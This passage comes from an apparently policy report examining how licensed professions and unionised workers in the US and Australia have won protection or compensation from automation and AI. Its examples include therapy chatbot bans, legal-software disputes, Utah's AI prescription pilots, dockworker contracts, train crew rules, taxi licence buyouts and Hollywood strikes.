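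Firm moral opposition also seems to come from a minority. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose the technology, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. This can be consistent with Friis and Riley's finding that much opposition fades as AI improves. Many people may object to automating a job only because they expect AI to do it badly, while a smaller group objects on principle.

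### Help for some workers, protection for others

When someone loses a job, people ask who needs money. When a machine could take over a job, they ask whether the work ought to be human. Four occupations show how the answers can differ. The table applies the experiments' general findings to typical workers, so it is a prediction rather than a survey result:

| Worker | Sympathy for compensation | Support for keeping AI out of the job |
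|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Higher: usually has no degree | Low: people accept the automation of clerks' work |
| Programmer | Lower: usually has a degree and good pay | Probably low: the work involves little personal care |
| Therapist | Lower: has a degree | High: people object on moral grounds |
| Childcare worker | Higher: low pay and often no degree | High: people object on moral grounds |

A government that followed these preferences would give the secretary money, keep the therapist's job for a human and do relatively little for the programmer. It would not favour professionals as a group, and it would not treat all clerical workers as undeserving, since their lower pay and education strengthen their claim to compensation.

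But compensating secretaries takes public money, while requiring therapists to be human costs the government almost nothing. If legislators prefer cheap measures, therapists could get protection long before secretaries get compensation, even though the public would rather give money to secretaries.

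## How do licensed professions keep out competitors and software?

By the summer of 2026, at least seven American states had restricted the use of AI in psychotherapy, which requires an occupational licence. No state had reserved programming or typing for humans, and neither job requires a licence. Licensed workers are already protected by a restriction when a new competitor appears, whereas steelworkers had to wait for a president who wanted tariffs.

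### From a definition to a warning letter

A licensing law usually works in four steps:

1. The legislature defines a practice, such as dentistry, and forbids anyone without a licence to do it for pay.
2. A state board decides who qualifies and, in most cases, writes rules for the profession.
3. Someone complains about an unlicensed provider. Often it is a licence holder who has lost customers.
4. The board tells the provider to stop, and can then seek a fine, a court order or a prosecution.

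The law covers an activity, so the board needs no new legislation to act against a new kind of competitor. Dentists in North Carolina used this power against salons and mall kiosks that whitened teeth, although the state's law did not specify whether whitening was dentistry. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), dentists complained to the board mainly about the kiosks' low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, and the kiosks and salons stopped offering whitening.

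Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused them of shutting out rivals, and the Court agreed by six votes to three. It held that a state must actively supervise a board if "a controlling number of decisionmakers are active market participants". Without that supervision, competitors and the government can sue the board as they would a cartel.

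Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, read the laws behind all 1,790 state licensing boards and found that 1,515 of them, or 85%, must have a majority of members who hold the licence the board issues. Allensworth also read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that seats reserved for the public were often vacant. In New Jersey, two court reporters sometimes made decisions for a board that was supposed to have six members. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against licensing, counts 23 states where a trade association nominates people to at least one board, in its *Report shows special interests dominate licensing board nominations*.

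More than a dozen lawsuits followed the 2015 ruling. Teladoc, which offers medical appointments by phone and video, challenged a Texas rule requiring doctors to first meet a patient in person, and the Texas legislature removed the requirement in 2017. The ruling still allows a state to keep a board run by licence holders if the state supervises the board's decisions.

### Barbers need licences and programmers do not

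About 5% of American workers needed a licence in the 1950s and nearly 30% in 2008, according to Klein (2022). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* gives a lower figure, 21.6%, but it comes from a different survey and does not show that licensing has declined. Licences are more common among professionals than among other workers, with some large exceptions:

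| Occupations | Usual class of worker | Share with a licence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | Professional | 71.3% |
| Legal | Professional | 59.8% |
| Education and libraries | Professional | 48.3% |
| Personal care, including barbers | Service worker | 30.4% |
| Installation and repair | Blue-collar | 18.8% |
| Construction and mining | Blue-collar | 16.3% |
| Office and administrative support | Clerical | 8.9% |
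| Factory production | Blue-collar | 8.6% |
| Computing and mathematics | Professional | 6.4% |

Programmers and other computing staff are less likely to hold a licence than factory workers. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) point out in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* that barbers, practical nurses and truck drivers need one in nearly every state. Many of these workers nevertheless earn no more than the median wage. If licences decide who gets protection from AI, doctors and barbers will be better protected than programmers, and secretaries will have almost no protection.

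### How doctors and lawyers defend their ground

Licensed professions also have to defend their exclusive right to the work in the legislature, where rivals can ask for permission to do it too. The longest-running American example concerns nurse practitioners, nurses with a master's degree or doctorate who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. In many states, scope-of-practice laws limit what they may prescribe or require a doctor to supervise them.

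*The Demand for Healthcare Regulation* (McMichael, 2017) used data on political spending in state elections and found that states were more likely to keep restrictions on nurse practitioners where doctors' groups spent more, and more likely to give nurse practitioners independence where hospitals spent more. Spending by nurses' own groups had a smaller effect. Doctors may give most to legislators who already agree with them, so the link does not prove that spending changed the laws. But the pattern fits each side's interests, since hospitals pay nurse practitioners much less than doctors. Hospitals and insurers could have the same reason to support medical AI, which would put doctors in conflict with their own employers.

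Doctors do not always succeed in limiting competition from nurse practitioners. McMichael's *Occupational Licensing and the Opioid Crisis* (2020) counts 14 states, including the District of Columbia, that let nurse practitioners work independently in 2011. By the end of 2018, 14 more allowed it, over the objections of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' lobby. Both the Obama and the Trump administrations favoured more independence for nurse practitioners.

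Many professions fight over licensing rules every year. The American Medical Association's *April 24, 2026* (2026), an update on state lobbying, reports that bills to let optometrists perform surgery failed in Maine, New Hampshire and New Mexico. Kansas and Tennessee passed similar bills. Bills to let psychologists prescribe drugs failed in Tennessee and Washington. Nurse practitioners seek patients' support by pointing to waiting times. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *New Survey Shows Michiganders Face Growing Wait Times* reports that three-quarters of Michigan voters supported making it easier to choose a nurse practitioner, though the poll was part of the association's campaign.

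Lawyers have a more direct advantage, because they hold about a third of the seats in the US House of Representatives. In *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law*, Matter and Stutzer (2015) tested whether this affects tort law, which lets people sue for injuries and other harm. About $265 billion passed through the tort system in 2010. Roughly 30% or more of it went to lawyers' fees, so reforms that cap damages or discourage lawsuits reduce lawyers' income.

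The study covers 64 votes in Congress and 17 state legislatures between 1995 and 2014. It compares legislators who had practised law with those who had not, holding party, ideology and other traits constant. Lawyers were 7.3 percentage points less likely to vote for restrictive reforms in Congress and 6.9 points less likely in the states. They were more likely to support the few bills that made it easier to sue.

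Matter and Stutzer checked several explanations for the gap, including that lawyers see the value of lawsuits or represent voters who do. Lawyers did not vote differently from other legislators in random samples of votes on other subjects. The gap was much the same among legislators who had won close races between a lawyer and a non-lawyer, whose voters should be similar. In the states, lawyers who could not run again because of term limits supported extending tort law even more strongly, so they were probably not just following public opinion. Expert knowledge could still explain part of the gap, since a lawyer may understand better than a farmer what a cap on damages does to an injured client.

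This is some of the best evidence that legislators' backgrounds affect whose income they protect, but it supports a narrower claim than the class explanation. Legislators who were lawyers protected their own profession and voted like other legislators on other matters. The study provides no evidence that they would also protect financial analysts or programmers, who share their education but not their occupation.

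### Does licensing protect customers or incomes?

The usual argument for licensing is that customers cannot judge the work themselves. A patient may not learn that a surgeon is incompetent until it is too late, and if patients cannot tell good surgeons from bad ones, good surgeons have little reason to pay for longer training. A licence sets a minimum standard, which can also protect third parties, such as people walking past a building site. The argument against it is that the same minimum keeps out competitors, so licence holders can charge more whether or not their work is better.

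Kleiner and Soltas estimated both effects at once. They used occupations that some states license and others do not, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. For each occupation they compared states where many workers held a licence with states where few did, after allowing for general differences between states. Going from no licensed workers to all licensed workers:

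- raised wages by 15%;
- raised hours per worker by 3%;
- reduced the number of people in the occupation by 29%.

Customers seemed to value the extra quality enough to offset 80% of the rise in price. Even so, Kleiner and Soltas calculate that licensing reduced the combined benefit to workers and customers by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of that loss, because higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training. States often exempt existing workers from new requirements, which helps explain why those workers support licensing even though newcomers lose from it.

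These results provide little evidence about doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them and there is no unlicensed state to compare. An extrapolation to such occupations suggests that licensing raises customers' willingness to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile.

Evidence on quality also varies by occupation. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) found that stricter licensing of home services such as plumbing and painting went with less competition and higher prices on an online platform, but not with better reviews or more returning customers. Reviews would miss dangerous faults that customers don't notice. Research on midwives found that licensing this previously unregulated occupation in the early 20th century reduced deaths of mothers and babies.

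The dispute between doctors and nurse practitioners has produced a more careful test. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, allowed nurse practitioners to work without supervision. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, studied 1.1 million visits to the agency's emergency departments. Among patients who came to the same department at the same hour of the week and time of year, the chance of seeing a nurse practitioner depended on who was on duty. Since patients did not choose their arrival time by the staff rota, the study treats these differences as largely random.

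Patients who saw nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer and cost 7% more to treat. They were 20% more likely to have a preventable hospital admission within 30 days, though deaths did not clearly differ. Giving nurse practitioners a quarter of all patients would have cost the agency $129 million more a year, even after counting their lower pay. The extra cost would have been about a fifth as large if they had treated the simplest quarter of cases.

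The American Medical Association has publicised these findings in *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. They support the claim that doctors' training matters in emergency medicine, but Chan and Chen also found that skill varied more within each profession than between the two. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen doctor up to 38% of the time. A licence is therefore a rough guide to skill, and reserving simple cases for doctors is harder to defend than reserving difficult ones.

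AI makes it more pressing to ask whether licensing protects patients or incomes, because a regulator can test a program on thousands of cases before it is used on patients. Where software does a task as well as a licensed person, safety is no longer a reason to keep it out, and the only reason left is to protect the income of license holders.

### Therapy, titles and insurance claims

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or detect clients' emotions. It may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves the plan. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The state's professional licensing department enforces the law and can fine offenders.

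Nevada had already banned companies from offering AI programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This wording closes a gap in older licensing laws. Under those laws, a board could argue that a chatbot was practising therapy without a licence, but its owner could reply that software is not a person, or that it only supplies information. Legislators wrote new rules so that courts would not have to settle the question. The fine can reach $15,000 per violation, according to Quartz (2026).

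Five more states followed in 2026, mostly by using their power to license therapists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Colorado's law prohibits AI therapy chatbots and limits how licensed therapists may use AI. Maine's lets only licensed professionals provide or advertise therapy, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). Utah instead allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are software and protect what users tell them.

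The sponsors gave safety as their reason. Bob Morgan, the Illinois legislator behind the ban, said in Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) that the state would shut down bots that pretend to be therapists. The Consumer Federation of America, which supported the law, had found chatbots that invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* quotes a supporter who mentions teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots. But those chatbots were not therapy products, so a ban on AI therapy might not have covered them.

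Therapists gain from the bans as well. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers, many of whose members are therapists, backed the law there. Many Americans cannot find a therapist, so states concerned only with safety could also test products and approve those that work. The law firm Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* says some studies have found that therapy chatbots improve users' symptoms. But a ban is much simpler to write and enforce than a testing system, so choosing one does not prove that legislators were protecting therapists' pay. The American Psychological Association prefers uniform federal rules.

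Other laws protect a title or a single decision. The main supporters were usually the people whose work the law concerned:

| Law | What only a human may do | What software may still do | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Therapy | A therapist's paperwork | Social workers; consumer groups |
| Oregon, 2025 | Use the title of nurse | Many of a nurse's tasks, subject to other laws | Oregon Nurses Association |
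| California, 2025 | Claim or imply a health licence | Give general health information | California Medical Association; a service workers' union |
| California, in force since 2025 | Refuse cover because care is medically unnecessary | Sort and approve claims | California Medical Association |
| Arizona, in force since July 2026 | Refuse cover because care is medically unnecessary | Sort and approve claims | Arizona Medical Association |

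The title laws are the weakest of these. An Oregon hospital can replace some of a nurse's work with software as long as it doesn't call the software a nurse. The insurance laws go further, but doctors had a reason to want a human check even if no reviewer's job was at risk, because their incomes depend on insurers paying for treatment. Patients also want insurers to pay. Julie Willoughby, a sponsor of Arizona's law, is also an emergency nurse, so her position resembles that of the lawyers who vote on tort reform.

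All these laws came before AI had displaced many therapists, nurses or insurance doctors. The professions could act early because they already had lobbyists, a state agency and a legal definition of their work. The public also supported them, at least on therapy.

### Can a chatbot practise law?

Every state forbids practising law without a licence, and courts and bar associations applied the rule to software long before ChatGPT. In January 1999 a federal judge banned the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and contracts using customers' answers to its questions. A committee of the Texas Supreme Court had sued under the existing law. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such programs if they carried a clear notice that they do not replace a lawyer's advice.

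Something similar happened in North Carolina. The state bar objected to LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, and LegalZoom sued it under competition law in 2015, a few months after the dental board ruling. They settled, and in 2016 the legislature allowed such services on conditions, including that a local lawyer review the blank forms. In both states, existing licensing rules were used to block or threaten software, and the legislature then passed a law allowing it. Lawyers in those legislatures either did not try to protect their profession or failed to do so.

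Chatbots are harder to fit into these exemptions because they answer any question and adapt the answer to the user's case. In January 2023 DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", planned to have AI tell a defendant what to say in traffic court. Its founder dropped the plan, saying that bar officials had threatened prosecution. An Illinois law firm sued the company for practising without a licence, but a judge dismissed the case because the firm could not show that it had lost anything. The Federal Trade Commission later required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for falsely advertising that its product could match a human lawyer, a penalty that a company with a better chatbot could avoid.

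A larger test began in March 2026, when an American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI. It alleged that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The company sued because it objected to having to answer legal filings, and no lawyers' association brought the case. Cheap legal help can create problems for insurers, landlords and lenders, so they may also benefit from the licensing rules for lawyers.

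Some regulators have instead loosened their rules. Since 2020 the Utah Supreme Court has let approved companies try legal services that its usual rules would forbid, including some that rely on software. Arizona has let people who are not lawyers own law firms since 2021. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England authorised Garfield AI, a firm whose software helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The software is not allowed to suggest case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for its work.

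California considered an experiment like Utah's. In 2021 the chairs of the legislature's two judiciary committees, both lawyers, wrote to the state bar to object, arguing that corporate owners would put profit before clients. In 2022 the legislature restricted the bar's work on the idea. This fits Matter and Stutzer's finding, though one case cannot show whether legislators with other backgrounds would have decided differently.

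### Utah lets software prescribe

Utah has begun to let AI write drug prescriptions, one of the tasks that doctors guard most closely. A 2024 law allows the state's AI office to suspend rules for a company during a trial. Under the first agreement on prescriptions, Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions.

A second trial, which began on October 5, 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

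| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so a mistake should rarely be dangerous. This resembles Chan and Chen's result for nurse practitioners, who compared best with doctors on simple cases. It also resembles how hospitals train junior doctors, supervising them closely at first and spot-checking them later.

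The third stage matters most for doctors' jobs. While a physician approves every prescription, the software saves some time, but each patient still needs a doctor. Once the physician checks only a sample, one doctor can cover many thousands of patients. When the renewals trial began, the AMA warned that AI could put patients at risk if physicians weren't involved. But Utah's doctors could not use their licences alone to stop either trial, because the state, which grants those licences, had agreed to make an exception.

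### Does a licence save the job?

A licence reserves certain tasks for the people who hold it, but it does not require an employer to hire a set number of them. The American Bar Association told lawyers in 2024 that they may use generative AI as long as they understand its limits and check its output. Suppose a law partner has eight junior lawyers who review contracts, and AI lets three of them do the same amount of work. The firm still obeys every rule if a lawyer checks and signs the result. The other five would keep their licences but have no work, unless lower prices brought in more clients.

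Support staff have even less protection. About 40% of people in legal occupations have no licence, and many of them are paralegals and legal assistants. The Illinois therapy law explicitly lets clinics use AI for administration, which is the work of receptionists and billing clerks. A law that requires human therapists may speed up the loss of clerical jobs, because office work is then the main place a clinic can save money with AI.

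Human review can also become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payments for routine care. If the figures are right, the doctors' review didn't protect patients or preserve many jobs. Arizona's law is meant to prevent this by requiring the reviewing doctor to use independent judgement, but an inspector would find that hard to verify.

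Few data show how much work licences preserve. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, surveyed 14,245 American workers in April 2026 for *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*. It estimates that 60.4% of jobs have at least one nontechnical barrier to automation. Legal rules are one such barrier, but the most common is customers' preference for a person, which is present in 62.7% of jobs with such a barrier, down from 73.6% a year earlier. Workers may be losing confidence that customers will insist on a human. Laws change more slowly than customers' preferences, so a licence could become more valuable as people get used to AI.

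Computing and mathematical workers reported barriers more often than any other group, at 78.2%, although hardly any of them hold a licence. Most of the barriers they reported must have come from customers, costs or company policy. They were also describing their own jobs, and people who work with AI every day may overestimate how much their employer needs them.

SHRM also found that job advertisements had fallen since November 2022 by about 25% in the half of occupations with the lowest risk of displacement, and by nearly 40% or more in the riskier groups. SHRM counts an occupation as risky if many of its jobs are already at least half automated and have no barrier to displacement, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a licence from the effect of work being hard to automate. Researchers could isolate the effect of a licence by comparing occupations that some states license and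 others do not, as Kleiner and Soltas did, and checking whether AI reduces hiring less where a licence is required.

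## When have organised workers won limits on machines?

Dockworkers have won more protection from machines than most professionals have, although their job requires neither a degree nor an occupational licence. Their contract for ports from Maine to Texas forbids employers to open a fully automated terminal before October 2030. Dockworkers can get such terms because they can stop a large part of the country's trade within hours. Other workers without that power have sued, lobbied for laws and sought state money, with mixed results.

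### The West Coast bargain of 1960

In the 1950s, dockworkers' contracts on the US West Coast limited how much cargo a sling could carry and set a minimum number of people to unload a ship. A typical gang had eight people in the ship's hold, four of whom rested while the other four worked. Dockworkers had to move cargo that arrived on one pallet onto another before a crane could lift it aboard.

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union gave up most of these rules in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers could change their methods and use labour-saving machines, and the minimum number of workers in the hold fell to four. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing it to $29 million in total. If the union struck in breach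 of the deal, employers could withhold up to $13,650 of their payments for each day of the strike.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) describes what dockworkers got:

- Employers could not lay off fully registered workers because of higher productivity.
- If machines reduced the available work, the fund would top up their pay to 35 hours a week.
- Those with 25 years of service received $7,920 on retirement, worth more than $80,000 in 2026 prices, on top of their pension.

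Hours never fell far enough to trigger the pay guarantee. By 1966 the fund had set aside $13 million for the guarantee, and it shared this money among the fully registered men, at about $1,223 each.

Unlike most workers displaced by imports, these men had their compensation arranged before the machines came, and nobody had to prove what had caused a loss of work. The firms that gained from the machines, rather than taxpayers, paid for it. But the deal did not stop the number of union dockworkers, clerks and foremen on the coast from falling from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, mostly because the union and the employers jointly restricted hiring as older men left.

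Containers then reduced dock work much faster than anyone had planned for in 1960. A second fund, for 1966 to 1971, ran out of money. In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers began a strike that closed the ports for a total of 134 days, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*. They won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers and 18 hours for those on probation.

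They won this without much help from officials. President Nixon obtained a court order that sent them back to work for 80 days, and Congress passed a law to force the dispute into arbitration, though the strike ended before Nixon signed it. The union had also won a tax on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge struck it down. A union that can close the ports seems to benefit from sympathetic officials, but it does not need them.

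Later West Coast contracts followed the same pattern. In 2002 the employers promised every union dockworker a job until retirement and won the right to bring in new technology. They did not have to replace retiring marine clerks, who keep cargo records, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. The current contract, quoted in the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, says that robotic terminals will displace dockworkers and forbids the union from obstructing the terminals.

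The remaining full-time registered clerks on the West Coast earned $252,000 on average in 2024, more than the $225,000 earned by the people who move the cargo, according to *Contract Highlights* from the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers. They are clerical workers, and much of their work resembles that of the shipping clerks and secretaries whom AI threatens elsewhere, so neither their class nor their skills can explain why they earn several times as much as those workers.

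### The East Coast strike of 2024

A different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts. On October 1, 2024, five weeks before a presidential election, it began its first coastwide strike since 1977. The strike ended after three days, when the employers agreed to raise wages by 62% over six years. The two sides had not yet settled the dispute over automation.

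President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike, as Nixon had done, but he refused despite demands from business groups, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Talks on automation broke down in November. In December, President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders and said that the savings from automation were "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" it caused. The two sides settled a week before a second strike was due. The union's president, Harold Daggett, gave Trump full credit, but the threat of another strike was probably at least as important. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract (Fortune, 2025).

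USMX's *Master Contract*, the agreement between the union and the employers' alliance, sets these limits on machines until September 30, 2030:

1. Employers may not use fully automated equipment, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction", or operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely.
2. An employer that wants other new technology must first notify the union and negotiate over staffing for up to 120 days.
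3. If the local talks fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, after which it goes to an arbitrator.
4. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers, and if it refuses to admit the violation, they may stop work.

Employers may still install new yard cranes that workers operate remotely, provided each crane has at least one operator while it serves both ships and trucks. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing, which at one New Jersey terminal lets an operator handle several at a time. The union had already won the ban on full automation in 2018, so its main gain on technology in 2025 was the minimum staffing for new, partly automated cranes.

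Dockworkers on this coast also receive a share of the savings from containers. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid a "container royalty" on cargo that union members no longer pack or unpack by hand. The royalty began at $1 a ton, and two of today's royalties, each also $1 a ton, go to workers as extra pay. This compensation grows as the machines handle more cargo, which no government program in this history provides for.

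Employers argued that they needed the technology because most ports have no spare land. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) reports that one terminal with modern cranes had nearly doubled the number of containers it handled. That figure comes from the employers' side of a negotiation, and the contract allows those cranes. If the limits keep ports slower or more expensive than they could be, importers and their customers bear much of the cost.

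### Two people on a train, none in a truck

Train crews won their protection through a regulator. American freight trains carried about five people in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, so better technology had already removed most of the crew before any federal rule set a minimum. In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and its oil cars exploded, killing 47 people. The accident gave unions a strong safety argument for keeping the second person.

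Even so, the rule took 11 years. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed it in 2016 and dropped it in 2019, during Trump's first term, because accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court overturned that decision in 2021. Under Biden, the agency proposed the rule again and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. It issued the rule in April 2024, and six railroads and two trade groups challenged it in court.

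The second Trump administration's lawyers defended the rule in court alongside the conductors' union, SMART-TD (2025), although Trains' *Regulatory News Wire top stories of 2024, No. 9* (2024) had suggested the administration might abandon it. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one on August 11, 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

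The rule makes two-person crews the default but allows exceptions. Small and regional railroads can run many trains with one person after notifying the agency. The largest railroads need its approval, which they can get by showing that one person would be at least as safe as two. That will become easier to show as automatic controls improve, so the engineers' union, BLET, wants permanent protection. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that Congress declined to set a minimum crew and that no substantial data support one. The agency's own 2019 statement partly supports that criticism.

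Truck drivers in California asked for much the same thing and lost. In 2023 the Teamsters union sponsored a bill to require a human safety driver in heavy self-driving trucks for at least five years. One union leader estimated that a quarter of a million jobs in the state were at stake, according to Fortune (2023). Technology companies and business groups opposed the bill (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023). The legislature passed it by 36 votes to 2 and 69 to 4 in its two chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. Legislators did not override him, though both votes had been well above the two-thirds required.

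Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill a year later. The *AB 2286 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) notes that 35 jurisdictions, including Texas and Arizona, had authorised tests of heavy self-driving vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. A governor who fears losing an industry to Texas has a reason to resist such a bill, whatever class the drivers belong to. Ports cannot move to another state, so dockworkers can hold out more easily.

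California has since allowed heavy trucks to drive with nobody on board, under rules of April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A manufacturer must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a driver, then for another 500,000 without one, before it can offer a commercial service. At least 100,000 miles of each stage must be in California. Trucks that carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads still need a human driver, as do household removal trucks.

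The rules also let people assist the vehicles remotely, and the state accepts foreign driving licences for this work. A trucking firm could therefore replace a driver with software and move the remaining human work abroad.

No such requirement protects taxi drivers either. California has allowed driverless cars to carry paying passengers for several years, and Waymo, the largest operator, was carrying more than a million passengers a month in the state by September 2025.

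Railway workers and truck drivers could both argue for limits on safety grounds. Polling cited in the Assembly paper found that 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks. But railway unions represent workers on every major freight railroad, and a federal law already required the regulator to write rules for "every area of railroad safety". Most truck drivers do not belong to the Teamsters, and the agency that regulates self-driving vehicles in California wanted to allow driverless trucks.

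### Paying for taxi licences

Software from Uber and similar services let almost anyone with a car compete with taxi drivers. Many cities had limited the number of taxis by law, so taxi licences had become valuable property. In Sydney, licences sold for an average of about A$425,000 at their peak in 2011, according to The Conversation's *Taxi driver compensation for Uber is unfair and poorly implemented*.

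New South Wales, Sydney's state, legalised ride-hailing services and at first offered each taxi licence owner A$20,000 per licence, up to A$40,000. The owners kept pressing for more. In November 2022, four months before a state election, the government raised the total to A$905 million. The NSW Liberal Party's *NSW Government delivers record $905 million assistance package to taxi licence holders* (2022) describes the package as more than double Victoria's and more than nine times Queensland's. The NSW Taxi Council (2022) put the number of licence holders in the state at roughly 5,000, which makes the average about A$180,000 each.

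Mike Baird, the New South Wales premier who had allowed Uber to operate, said taxi owners should get money, although video stores ruined by Netflix had not, because the government had "sold and regulated" the taxi licences. Naked Capitalism's *Australian State Government Bails Out Owners of Taxi Licenses* (2022) quotes his statement. The Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, had also sold licences, but it refused to pay. Its minister told the legislature that the government would not guarantee a return to people who had bought them in the last century, according to the ACT Hansard (2019). So selling licences did not by itself oblige a government to compensate their owners. New South Wales also had thousands of owners, an effective lobby and an election coming.

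Most of this money went to owners, whether or not they drove. The Australian Taxation Office's *Taxi industry assistance payments and passenger levies* describes one-off payments and hardship support for eligible licence holders. Drivers who rented taxis by the shift also lost income to Uber, but they had no licence on which to base a claim. Some of them later got money from Uber, which agreed in 2024 to pay A$271.8 million to settle a lawsuit by more than 8,000 Australian taxi owners, operators and drivers.

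New York City offered loans and debt relief instead of buying taxi licences back. Many drivers there had borrowed heavily for licences that cost over $1 million at their peak in 2014. After a hunger strike in 2021, the city agreed to guarantee reduced loans of up to $170,000. The guarantee did not help drivers who owned no licence, since they had no such loan.

Taxi drivers and owner-drivers are mostly working-class, so the payments count against the class explanation. But the payments, like the aid for American farmers, went mainly to owners rather than to people who stood to lose only their work.

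### Writers and actors

Screenwriters are the unionised workers most like programmers. Many people in both groups have degrees, none needs a licence, and language models can now produce much of what they write. Unlike programmers, nearly all film and television writers at the big American studios belong to a union, the Writers Guild.

The writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and the actors for 118, with AI among the main disputes in both cases. The writers' 2023 contract did not ban AI. It said that:

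- software could not count as a writer, and a studio could not use a machine's draft to reduce a human writer's credit or rights;
- a studio could not require a writer to use AI, and had to say when material it handed over came from AI;
- most television series had to employ at least three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes.

The last of these is a staffing rule like those on the docks. It may protect more jobs than the clauses on AI, because a studio cannot meet it by hiring one writer to work with a chatbot.

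The actors concentrated on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a person's face, body or voice. Under their 2023 contract, a studio needed a performer's consent to create and use one. If the replica did work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the studio generally had to pay the performer for the days saved. The contract gave actors much less control over "synthetic performers", which are wholly invented characters. Before using one in a role that a human would have played, studios had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

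Hollywood unions took far longer to win than the dockworkers did, probably because studios could keep selling films and programmes they had already made. Video game performers, who wanted similar protection, struck for almost eleven months from July 2024. The disputes differ in many ways, but employers have less reason to concede when they can wait out a strike.

Several states turned parts of these agreements into law. Tennessee acted first, in March 2024, to protect singers' voices from imitation by AI. In September 2024 California made it harder to enforce vague contract clauses that let a replica do a performer's work, if the performer negotiated without a lawyer or a union. A second California law requires the heirs' consent to use a replica of a dead performer. New York passed a similar law on contracts, and since June 2026 has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers.

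Newsom signed the California laws in the same month that he vetoed the second bill on self-driving trucks. The replica laws required little of the studios, which had already accepted similar terms and given the actors most of what they wanted, while the truck bill would have prevented companies from selling their main product in the country's largest state. This difference weakens the class explanation, even if a governor is more likely to know actors than truck drivers.

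### Who pays, and who is left out

These deals protect people who already have the job or the licence. Others often pay for them:

| Deal | Who pays | Who gets less or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Shipping employers | Workers not fully registered; people never hired |
| East Coast docks, 2025 | Shipping employers, and probably importers and consumers | New dockworkers, who start on much lower pay |
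| Train crews, 2024 | Railroads, and probably their customers | Crews on small railroads with exemptions |
| New South Wales taxis, 2022 | Passengers, through a levy on each trip | Drivers without a licence |
| Film and television, 2023 | Studios | Writers and performers outside the unions |

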